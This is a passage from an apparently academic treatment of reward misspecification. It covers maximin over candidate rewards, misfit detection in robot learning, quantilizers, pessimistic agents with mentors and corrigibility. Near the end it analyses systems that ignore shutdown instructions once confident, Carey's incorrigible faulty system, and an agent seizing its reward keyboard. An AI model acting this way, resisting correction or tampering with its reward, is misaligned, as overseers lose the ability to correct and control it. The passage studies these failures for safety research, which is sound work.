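The choice of distance matters as much as the size of the penalty. The easiest version to calculate uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which puts an infinite penalty on anything the model rules out. The designer here gave company no chance of mattering, so the schedule would be (6, 6, 0) at any positive penalty. If the designer had given it a 1% chance, with a penalty of 1 per unit of divergence, residents would keep about nine minutes of company, for a true score of 5.25. Simply averaging over the same 1% chance would leave them nine seconds.

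Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues support the formula with axioms about rational choice. One action is clearly better than another if it is better under every model in $Q$, after allowing for the chance that each model is wrong. When the models disagree, the formula ranks the actions cautiously. The axioms don't determine the penalty for departing from $Q$ or the list of states. A designer who never thought of company would list only the first state, so the adversary would have no other state to shift probability to.

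### Every reward function and its negative

A designer could include every possible reward function over outcomes to avoid leaving anything out. The set would then also contain the negative of each function, which is the case where Taylor's system could only shut down. If a policy changes any candidate's score by $\Delta$, it changes the score of that candidate's negative by $-\Delta$, so the policy's worst case is at best $-|\Delta|$, while shutting down scores zero.

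If the reward functions take values between −1 and 1, a policy that moves one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another has a worst-case value of −0.02. The penalty depends only on how much probability the policy moves, so curing a disease is penalized as much as causing one.

A smaller set can also lead to complete inaction. If the status quo maximizes some weighted average of the candidates, no policy can raise every candidate's score, because that would raise the average too. Doing nothing is then a maximin choice. This happened in the care home once the set included $v$ = 1/3. It also happens when the set contains a function and its negative, because their equally weighted average is zero for every policy, so no policy beats the status quo on it.

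The set of correlated rewards avoids this problem as long as $r$ is positive. Every average of its members correlates positively with the proxy, so in the example with options A, B and C, the reference policy is not the best choice under any of these averages. At $r$ = 0, the set contains $u$ and $-u$, so the policy can't guarantee any improvement.

Adding negatives to an incomplete list has a worse effect. The original care-home candidates reward only nursing and cleaning. If the negative of each is added, the system can no longer change the time spent on nursing or cleaning without risking a loss under some candidate. But it could leave staff idle for the four hours they now spend with residents without changing any candidate's score. The schedules (4, 4, 0) and (4, 4, 4) tie, although their true scores are 4 and 6.

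## Noticing that no candidate fits the feedback

A designer who never thinks of companionship cannot write a term for it, or list a state in which only companionship matters. But the manager of the care home may keep setting aside time for it, which no candidate reward function can explain. A system that checks for feedback none of its candidates explain can detect that the set lacks something, even if nobody yet knows what.

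### Whether any candidate is right

Updating a posterior does not include this check. Posterior probabilities measure how well the candidates fit compared with each other, not how well the best one fits. The designer who considered only three hypotheses about how often people prefer A (50%, 70% and 80%) had almost all the posterior probability on 50% after 10,000 comparisons, though the true figure was 60%. If the 50% hypothesis were true, A would have won about 5,000 comparisons, with a standard error of 50. A won 6,000, which is 20 standard errors away. A confidence set drawn around the best-fitting reward has the same weakness, because it always contains that reward, however badly it fits.

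Suppose the care home's manager can choose between (4, 4, 4) and (6, 6, 0) and picks (4, 4, 4) ten days in a row. Every candidate scores (4, 4, 4) at 2.00 and (6, 6, 0) at 2.45. In the Boltzmann model with β = 5, a person would choose the lower-scoring schedule 9.6% of the time, so ten such choices in a row would have a probability of about one in 16 billion. If the designer estimates β from the data instead, the best estimate is zero, which corresponds to choosing at random. Even then, the probability of this run would be only one in 1,024.

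Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, treated a low estimate of β as a warning that the candidate objectives might all be wrong. They pointed out that methods that track uncertainty about a person's objective still assume that one of the hypotheses is correct.

### Measuring the fit of a push

A robot arm carries a cup to a table while a person stands beside it. Its objective penalizes a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height above the table. When the person pushes the arm, the robot changes the weights and plans a new path. Suppose the person pushes the arm away because it is too close to them, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. If the push also lowers the arm slightly, an ordinary learner concludes that the person wants the cup nearer the table.

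The 2018 method handles a push as follows:

1. The robot works out how the push would change the rest of its path, and what feature values the changed path would have.
2. It finds the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values.
3. It compares the effort in the two pushes. If the person used much more force than necessary, they were probably trying to change something else.
4. It converts the comparison into a probability that its features explain the push.
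5. It changes its weights in proportion to that probability.

For the comparison in step 3, let $u$ be the actual push, $u^*$ the smallest equivalent push, $k$ the number of components in a push, and $D = \|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2$ the wasted effort. Under the Boltzmann model, the log-probability of the push is approximately $\frac{k}{2}\log\beta - \beta D$ plus a constant. Setting its slope to zero gives

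$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2D}.$$

Suppose a push has three components and the robot's only feature is height. A push of 4 units sideways and 1 unit down has a squared size of 17. A push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered the arm just as much with a squared size of 1, so the wasted effort is 16 and $\hat\beta = 3/(2 \times 16) \approx 0.09$. If the person had pushed 4 units down and half a unit sideways, the wasted effort would be only 0.25 and $\hat\beta$ would be 6.

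To interpret these numbers, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes whose purpose they knew, and measured how $\hat\beta$ varied when the robot had the relevant feature and when it did not. From this they calculate $p$, the probability that the robot's features explain a new push. The update is

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\, p\,\big(\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}}\big),$$

where $\hat\theta$ holds the weights, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the bracket is the change in feature values that the push caused. Ordinary learning from corrections sets $p$ to 1. If $p$ is zero, the push leaves the weights as they were.

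### The user study

In the recordings, twelve people each pushed the arm to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. The estimate $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes that corrected a feature the robot lacked still changed the features it had, so a learner that trusted every push would have learned from them.

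Twelve participants then corrected the robot during four tasks, using both the new method and ordinary learning, without knowing how either worked. In two tasks the cup was too high above the table, and in the other two the robot held it at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Bobu and colleagues measured regret as the gap in feature values between the path they told participants to teach and the path the robot took.

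| | Robot lacked the feature | Robot had the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the new method (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Distance the weights moved during learning | Shorter with the new method (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They did not report that the robot completed the task better (p = 0.35) or better understood what they wanted (p = 0.46). This is expected, because the robot still could not represent the missing feature and had only stopped drawing wrong conclusions about the other features. With twelve participants, the study could have missed small disadvantages of the new method on tasks where the robot had the feature.

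If a maximin designer gives less weight to a push that fits badly, candidates that the push would have removed stay in the set. This adds no new candidates, so the policy can still completely sacrifice the value that every candidate omits.

### Full demonstrations

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to demonstrations, in which a person moves the arm through the whole task. The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over the weights and β. When β is close to zero, every set of weights predicts the same random behaviour, so a demonstration that no set of weights fits well barely changes their probabilities. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the demonstration.

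This works only if the overall size of the weights is fixed. Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so a low β would otherwise mean nothing.

Twelve people moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues compared four situations:

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
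|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β and the correct weights for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β for every set of weights |
| The same, from a different starting point | No | High β on "avoid the laptop" for some demonstrations, low β for others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, correct weights from all twelve |

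In the third situation, some people moved the cup away from their body along a path that also avoided the laptop, so the robot was confident in a wrong explanation. In the fourth, the robot had the right feature, but the ideal path under that feature drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked like poor attempts.

### When the warning appears

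This check works only if the missing value changes the feedback in a way that the candidates and the assumed noise cannot explain.

A person who keeps pushing the robot away meets both conditions. Most of the force does nothing to change any feature in the robot's model. The repetition is further evidence, although the 2018 method doesn't use it because it evaluates each push separately. If the sideways part of each push were noise, equally likely to go either way, ten pushes would all go the same way with probability 1/512.

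The case of the raters who could not see that a program deleted records fails the first condition. The fitted reward predicts their choices exactly, so the system has no misfit to report. The case of the person who acted on an impatient discount rate is similar, because a single value for the later option explained all of their choices.

The demonstrations that avoided the laptop by accident met the first condition but not the second. So did the slow demonstrations from the person trying not to wake a child at night, because a lower weight on time explained the slowness. More varied feedback can help. If the person did the same task with no child asleep in the house, they would move fast, and no single weight on time would fit both sets of demonstrations.

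Larger families of reward functions weaken the check. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, because in an expressive family some wrong hypothesis can usually explain a single demonstration, and the mismatch appears only when no hypothesis can explain all the data. A richer family is more likely to include the value that matters, but if it doesn't, the check is less likely to detect the omission. Bobu and colleagues also cannot tell a missing value from a wrong model of how people choose, since both produce a low β. The gradual lowering of the cup shows how this could cause a false alarm.

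### Misfit in comparisons between answers

Comparisons among three answers can contradict the Bradley–Terry model, whereas comparisons between two cannot. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the model multiplies the odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and predicts that 69% prefer A to C. Suppose instead that 60% prefer C to A. No reward function can produce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measures misfit as the largest gap between the real choice probabilities and those of the best-fitting reward, which is 10 percentage points here.

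*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that preference cycles occur when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, raters might choose between A and B by accuracy and between B and C by tone.

A reward function fitted to a cycle can also be wrong about which kind of answer people favour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, *a* to *d*, of which *a* and *b* share some trait, such as agreeing with the user. 98% of people prefer *b* to *d*, 94% prefer *d* to *c*, and 64% prefer *c* to *b*. The average log-odds of preferring an answer with the trait to one without it, weighted by how often the model gives each answer, is about 0.32. Yet the best-fitting reward function scores the answers with the trait about 0.07 lower on average. A designer who looked only at the fitted rewards would not notice this error, but comparing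 their predictions with actual choices would reveal a poor fit, because they predict that 57% of people prefer *b* to *d*, which is 41 points too low.

This kind of check catches inconsistent preferences, so it can miss a shared blind spot that is consistent, such as a constant bonus for length. Disagreement among raters can also go unnoticed. A 60–40 split may mean that each rater chooses A 60% of the time, or that 60% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Qin and colleagues proved that comparisons between two answers cannot in general separate such groups, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

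Even a reward that predicts the training data accurately can be a poor target for optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a reward predicts in training which answers people accept, but optimising it lowers the true acceptance rate.

A designer can also hedge against misfit without testing for it. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines a model of preferences with a model of the reference policy, so that its estimate converges to the right answer if either model is correct. This protects against a wrong model of how people choose, but not against raters who consistently prefer the wrong thing, because the target is still what the raters prefer.

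### Teaching the missing feature

Once a robot has detected a poor fit, it needs to find out what is missing. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person for several feature traces if $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold after a correction. Each trace shows the missing feature on its own. The person moves the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away.

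Each trace supplies many comparisons, because every earlier position should have more of the feature than every later one. Ten traces of 20 positions give 10 × 190 = 1,900 such pairs. Another 90 pairs label the starting positions as about equal to one another, and the end positions likewise. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry model. The robot then adds the feature to its objective with a weight of zero and uses the push it could not explain to set the new weight.

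The traces define the new feature, distance from the laptop, but only the push shows whether the person wants more or less of it and how much it matters compared with speed. A maximin designer would be safer keeping a range of weights on that feature than settling on one after a single push.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method by learning six features on a real robot arm, including keeping a cup upright and keeping away from a person. They report that it needed less human input than learning a reward function directly from demonstrations, and that the resulting rewards generalised better. They found it hard to train on positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated by chance in the data. The method also assumes that the person knows what they were correcting and can show it. Distance from an object is easy to trace, but slowing down near one is harder.

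*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) applies the same technique to learning from demonstrations. There, the person has to teach every feature separately before demonstrating the whole task, so nothing prompts them to teach a feature they have forgotten.

### Asking what the designer expected

Traces rely on someone objecting to what the robot does, whereas the system in *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) asks questions before it acts. The paper treats a reward function as a designer's attempt to bring about expected behaviour, such as reaching a goal and never entering certain states. The reward function is misspecified if some policy that is optimal under it in the robot's real environment violates one of these expectations.

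Under this definition, even a complete set of reward functions may not help. Suppose a supervisor wants a robot to press the switch that leads to a safe state, but is wrong about which switch does so. The supervisor would accept only reward functions that lead the robot to press the wrong one. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that there may be no single reward function that satisfies the supervisor's expectations in both the supervisor's model of the environment and the real one, even though the expectation, to end in the safe state, is the same in both.

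Their method assumes that the designer checked the reward function against their own model of the environment. In that model, an optimal policy would never enter a forbidden state, and every optimal policy would reach the goals. The robot can therefore list two kinds of state:

- States that no optimal policy visits in the designer's model may be forbidden.
- States that every optimal policy visits in the designer's model may be goals.

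Both lists are too long, since the designer may not care about most of these states. The robot looks for a policy that avoids everything on one list and reaches everything on the other in the real environment. If no such policy exists, the robot uses a linear program to find the states that cause the conflict and asks whether it has to avoid or visit them. It repeats this until it finds a policy or shows that none exists.

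Suppose the designer in the care home example believes that volunteers visit every resident daily. In the designer's model, no schedule leaves a resident alone all day, so being alone all day is on the list of possibly forbidden states. If there are no volunteers, the schedule (6, 6, 0) leads to that state, and the system has to ask about it. The question reveals the missing value even though no reward function in the set accounts for company.

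The result is different if the designer's model is accurate and the designer forgot about company. The optimal schedule then leaves residents alone in the designer's model too, and the system removes that state from the list because it assumes the designer would have noticed. The method therefore finds wrong beliefs about the environment, but not values the designer overlooked despite having an accurate model. *Inverse Reward Design* similarly mistakes an omission for indifference.

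Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on small grid worlds in five domains. It needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the domain and grid size. A simplified version of inverse reward design asked no questions and violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new method cannot violate any if the answers are correct, which they always were in the tests because the program looked them up. It took up to about four minutes on grids of at most 144 squares. It also requires the designer's model of the environment in advance.

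### An exact check on the answers

If a shared mistake leaves the feedback looking consistent, as it did for the raters who could not see deleted records, evidence of the mistake has to come from outside the feedback. Sometimes an exact check is available, as with mathematics problems that have known answers. An auditor could likewise count the records before and after a program runs.

A few checks are enough to find a large mistake. Suppose a group of reward models predicts that 90% of a policy's answers are correct, but only 70% are. A random sample of 50 answers would contain about 35 correct ones instead of 45. If the prediction were right, fewer than one in 10,000 such samples would contain 35 or fewer correct answers. The sample has to come from the policy's answers after optimisation, because the mistake may be rare in the training data. The check also has to measure the value that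 the reward models leave out. For example, running a program's tests does not reveal deleted records if no test counts them.

### Two signals with independent errors

Without an exact check, a designer may have to use imperfect signals of quality, such as the two anchors that Afrin and Shihab use to separate a mistake shared by the judges from an anchor's own errors. Let $\bar e$ be the error of the judges' average score, and let the signals report the true quality plus errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. Subtracting each signal from the average score leaves $\bar e - \eta_1$ and $\bar e - \eta_2$, apart from the judges' generosity on that prompt. Their covariance is

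$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) - \mathrm{Cov}(\bar e, \eta_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(\bar e, \eta_2) + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1, \eta_2).$$

If the signals' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, only $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$ remains. It includes the error all the judges share, which cannot be detected from their scores alone.

In this example, the ten judges share nine-tenths of their error variance, so their average has an error variance of 0.91. Each signal is assumed to have an error variance of at least 0.5.

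| Errors of the two signals | Estimate from one signal | Estimate from both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, variance 0.5 each | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| Variance 0.5 each, of which they share 0.3 with each other | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| The judges' shared mistake, plus independent noise of variance 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The last row shows the dangerous case, in which the signals also overrate long answers, so the estimate falls almost to zero and the judges appear nearly perfect. Two reward models trained on similar preferences could easily produce this result. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend signals that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge. They confirmed the formula only in simulation, where the estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value.

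### The cost of a certificate

Afrin and Shihab also wanted a guarantee, with a stated probability, on how far the selected answer is overrated. They compare two answers to each of $n$ prompts, which cancels the judges' generosity, and estimate the error variance $\hat v$ from the two signals. To allow for chance, they add a correction:

$$v_{\text{upper}} = \hat v + C_1 C_2 \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

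Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the largest differences possible on the scoring scale, and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance that the true variance is higher. In the test on school mathematics, $C_1$ and $C_2$ were both 2, $\delta$ was 0.025 and $n$ was 80. The correction was 0.61, while the median estimate of the variance was 0.017. None of the 855 certificates, which covered different groups of judges, scoring rules and numbers of answers, bounded the error below the largest value possible.

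With the 100,000 or so pairs that they consider necessary, the correction would be about as small as the variance. Even that would probably not be enough with these settings. Their limit on the overrating of the best of $N$ answers is

$$\sqrt{2 v_{\text{upper}} \log(N/\delta)} + \frac{M}{3}\log(N/\delta),$$

where $M$ is the largest possible error, again 2. For 32 answers the last term alone is 4.8, and it does not shrink with more data. A tighter inequality that they also tried would give about 3.3 with 100,000 pairs, which is still above 2. A useful certificate would also need evidence that large errors are rare, and 80 pairs, or even 100,000, say little about errors that appear only when a policy searches for them.

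## Deferral, limits on optimisation and the cost in competitiveness

Without exact checks or a usable certificate, a designer who suspects a shared mistake seems to have two options. The designer can widen the candidate set until it covers the missing value, but this is difficult when nobody knows what is missing, and a set that is wide enough may make the system refuse good changes. The designer can instead limit how hard the system optimises, which makes it less capable. If these are the only options, protection against a shared blind spot always reduces performance.

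Competitiveness is how close a safeguarded system comes to the performance of one without the safeguard, so it depends on how we measure performance. In the care home, a system that keeps the current schedule scores 18% lower than the maximin schedule under every candidate reward function, but 22% higher under the true one. A buyer who compares the two systems by their candidate scores will choose the maximin system, which leaves residents on their own.

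Several methods need no list of human values, which makes them a good test of the dilemma. One uses the set of all rewards that correlate with a proxy under a reference policy. Others rely on precedent, random sampling from past behaviour, or a person who can step in.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that is uncertain about the whole world, not only the reward. Its candidates are world-models, which predict what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after any sequence of actions. At every step, the agent updates its posterior, keeps the most probable world-models whose combined probability exceeds β, and finds the maximin policy for that set.

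Such an agent avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would learn little by itself. It can therefore hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. It decides whether to ask as follows:

1. It draws one world-model at random according to the posterior probabilities, and one model of how the mentor behaves.
2. It calculates $X$, the value that the mentor would achieve in that world, on a scale from 0 to 1.
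3. It compares $X$ with $Y$, the highest worst-case value that any policy achieves across its own set.
4. It asks the mentor if $X$ is greater than $Y + Z$, where $Z$ is a random positive number, or if $Y$ is zero.

If $Z$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, an agent with $X$ = 0.8 and $Y$ = 0.5 asks 15% of the time.

The main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, including a catastrophe that the designers don't know how to describe. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

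$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ comes from the proof, which uses a copy of the true world-model. The copy makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and $c_E$ is its prior probability divided by that of $\mu$. Cohen and Hutter choose the class of world-models so that it contains such a copy for every event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory.

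Until $E$ happens, the copy and the true model predict everything equally well, so experience can't rule the copy out. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the set, and any plan that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers any plan with a positive worst case, and if there isn't one, it asks the mentor. The copy could still drop out if unlucky observations made the true model look improbable, but the chance that the true model's posterior probability ever falls to $1/n$ of its prior is at most $1/n$.

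Suppose the true world-model has a prior probability of 1% and the copy is a thousand times less probable. To have a 99% chance of never causing $E$, the agent needs β = 0.9999999. If the mentor first makes all the decisions for a while, and this raises the true model's probability to 90%, β can be about 0.99999. Both values are much higher than Cohen and Hutter's examples of 95% and 99%.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can do better than its mentor. In their example, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step, with heads earning 1 and tails ½, and the agent ends up with heads more than half the time. But these results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes.

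The theorems assume that the true world-model is in the class, that the mentor's policy is among the models of the mentor, that the agent observes its reward at every step, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. The first assumption is very weak if the class contains all computable world-models, but nobody can calculate the posterior over that class. Cohen and Hutter don't offer a practical algorithm for a powerful agent.

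### When the observed reward omits a value

Suppose the operators of a pessimistic care-home agent reward it only for nursing and cleaning. The safety theorem still gives the residents some protection, even though the reward ignores company. If they have never gone a day without company, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause such a day, because it would be unprecedented.

If such a day has happened once, perhaps because the mentor was short of staff, another one is no longer unprecedented, though two in a row may still be. The performance theorem doesn't protect the residents either, because it compares the agent with the mentor by observed reward. A mentor who chooses (4, 4, 4) earns 2.00 a day before any rescaling, and an agent that chooses (6, 6, 0) earns 2.45.

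Uncertainty about the reward could help if the time spent on company has never varied. A world-model in which the reward depends on company then fits the past as well as one in which it doesn't, so the set may contain both. But if company has varied and the reward hasn't changed with it, the first kind of world-model becomes improbable. *Inverse Reward Design* has the same weakness.

Cohen and Hutter informally discuss a similar ambiguity, in which an operator types the agent's reward into a computer. The reward could be the typed number itself or the operators' satisfaction. If it is the number, the agent would gain by taking over the keyboard. If the set includes both explanations, taking over the keyboard has a poor worst case. They present this only as a plausible motivation for pessimism. But if the operators are satisfied with a home where nobody visits the residents, both explanations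 omit company.

The safety theorem also doesn't always prevent slow changes. In the coin example, an observer testing whether the coin is fair will eventually become 99% certain that it is unfair, whatever β is. Reaching that certainty is also an unprecedented event, so an agent with β close to 1 probably doesn't make the choice that causes it. Together, these results imply that the mentor usually does, by flipping heads when the evidence is already close to the threshold. In a care home, an agent could similarly shorten visits for months, until an ordinary decision by the mentor leaves a resident alone for a day.

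The theorem behind this safety applies to good events as well as bad ones. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with the same high probability, causing an unprecedented event has no value to the agent, so it won't try a new treatment until the mentor has tried it. Every event is new in some respect, and β determines how simple an event must be before its novelty matters. Cohen and Hutter still expect the agent to outperform many human mentors, because people often fail to exploit patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain, but they have no experiments to support this.

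### Sampling from the best of known behaviour

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from a 2016 paper, is a much simpler way to stay near precedent. In the abstract published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor describes a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer ranks the plans that people might use by profit and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, rather than looking for the most profitable plan.

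Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the reference behaviour, and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. An action in the top fraction has probability $D(a)/q$, one on the boundary has at most that, and any other action has probability zero. So $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

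If $q$ = 0.01 and the reference behaviour has an average cost of 0.001, the quantilizer's average cost is at most 0.1. The designer doesn't need to know the cost function, because the inequality holds for every cost function.

Suppose that staff in the care home left the residents without company on one of the last 1,000 days, and that such a day has a cost of 1, so the average cost is 0.001. The schedule on that day was (6, 6, 0), which the candidates score higher than any other. A maximiser that could choose any past schedule would choose this one every day, at an average cost of 1. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 picks at random from the ten highest-scoring days, so it chooses (6, 6, 0) one time in ten, and its average cost is 0.1, which is exactly the bound.

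A similar bound applies to best-of-N sampling. An answer must appear among the N samples to be selected, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability under the language model. The expected harm is therefore at most N times the language model's. With the 12,500 samples that Coste and colleagues used, however, the bound allows any answer with a probability above one in 12,500 to be chosen every time.

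### Quantilizers as a maximin policy

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization is also a maximin rule. The true reward is $U(a) + I(a)$, where $U$ is the proxy and $I$ is everything the proxy leaves out. The designer knows only that $I$ is never positive and that it averages at least $-k$ under the reference behaviour. A quantilizer gives the best worst-case reward over the set of all reward functions that meet these two conditions.

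For any policy $S$, an adversary can put the whole omitted cost on the action whose probability $S$ has increased by the largest factor. If that factor is $1/q$, the expected cost is $k/q$. A designer who wants to limit the damage therefore has to limit this factor. Of all policies that keep it at or below $1/q$, the quantilizer has the highest proxy score.

The best $q$ depends on how fast the proxy score rises as $q$ falls. Suppose proxy scores under the reference behaviour are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $k$ = 0.001.

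| $q$ | Average proxy score | Largest expected cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

Each row allows ten times as much harm as the row above, while the gain in the proxy score keeps shrinking. The best value here is about 0.0033. A designer can therefore work out when to stop optimising, which was not possible from the worst-case value in the care home. Doing so requires assuming a figure for $k$, the average harm that ordinary behaviour already does in ways nobody has named.

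### Where the bound on cost fails

The omitted part also needs an upper limit. If it could add as much as 1 point to some actions, the guarantee at $q$ = 0.01 would be 99 points lower. Carey proves that if it has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the reference behaviour has any guarantee. The average under the reference behaviour can then be acceptable because the unnoticed good of one ordinary action offsets the unnoticed harm of others. A quantilizer might drop the good action and keep the harmful ones.

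Quantilizing one decision at a time also weakens the protection. Suppose staff leave residents without company on one day in 100, independently of other days. The probability that they do so ten days in a row is one in 10²⁰. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 that chooses each day's schedule separately will choose (6, 6, 0) every day, which makes ten days in a row without company certain. If it ranks and samples whole ten-day plans instead, the probability is at most one in 10¹⁸.

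*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to an agent that observes false rewards in some states. The agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward meets a threshold. If 1,000 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9 and at most 10 of them are false, the average true reward is at least 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89. An agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward may get nothing. Choosing at random works only if false rewards are a small minority among the high ones. In the care home they aren't, because the schedules that score highest all take time away from company.

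Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line on a hill, but the proxy rewarded only its distance to the right. In another, the proxy for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward. The third was a pinball game in which the designer didn't want the system to score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, systems trained to maximise the proxy did well on it and badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers beat them.

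Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. With $q$ = 0.01, the quantilizer was much better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game, because the omitted part there could only lower the score, yet the best results came from hopping. The trained networks only approximate a quantilizer, and they learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded attempts. In a discussion of risk-averse AI on Forethought's newsletter, an author told a reader that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

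### Why a system might stop deferring

A person who can stop the system provides a safeguard that doesn't depend on a set of candidate reward functions. Whether the system lets itself be stopped depends on its reasons for obeying. In an assistance game, the system tries to satisfy a person's reward function without knowing what that function is, so an instruction to shut down is evidence that continuing would be bad.

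Suppose a system is considering a plan worth 10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%, and shutting down is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. Deferring to a person who knows whether the plan is good, but gives the wrong instruction 1% of the time, is worth 5.9. After much more learning, the system is 99.9% sure that the plan is good. Acting is then worth 9.98 and deferring 9.89, because the person's occasional mistakes now reduce the expected value more than the system's own uncertainty does. The system therefore ignores the person's instruction.

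A system that expects to learn what people want by watching them has a reason to watch, but it needs to obey them only while obeying teaches it something. This is the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts a dispute over it between MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. MIRI argued that making systems uncertain about people's preferences won't make them safe.

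Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much worse this becomes when the system's assumptions are wrong. In Carey's game, action A is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the person and action B is worth 1. The person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the system assigns each a probability of 50%. With probability 10%, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus, so the system assigns A a value of 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person says. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, the person loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each, so the expected value is at most 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6, whatever strategy the person uses.

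A shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty system estimates that shutting down is worth 0 and continuing is worth at least 2. It is uncertain about $\theta$, but the reward functions for both values of $\theta$ contain the same sign error, which is a shared blind spot. Maximin doesn't help either. Under the faulty candidates, A's worst case is 2 and B is worth only 1, so maximin chooses A. Under the correct ones, A's worst case is −50, so maximin would choose B.

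Theorems that favour assistance games show that overriding a person's recommendation is beneficial on average if the system has the right posterior. Carey points out that a system with a wrong reward function or prior has a wrong posterior, which more evidence won't correct. A system can check whether its model predicts the person's instructions, but if the check detects only some kinds of error, the system remains unresponsive to correction for the others.

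Ambiguity can also make further observation useless while the system is still unsure. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers two goals, where every best action for one is also best for the other. Suppose the person's real goal has one best action, the other goal has that action and three more, and the two start out equally likely. If a perfectly rational person takes the shared action once, the probability of the real goal rises only to 80%. If both goals have the same single best action, the probability stays at 50% however often the person acts.

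Systems that modify themselves might lose the ability to learn from corrections. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a system that simplifies its own hypotheses to do better on a narrow metric may drop what it needs to represent concepts such as consent or deception, and would then treat corrections about those concepts as noise. The paper supports this with theory and illustrative experiments, and does not claim to have shown it in deployed systems.

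### Replies to the deference problem

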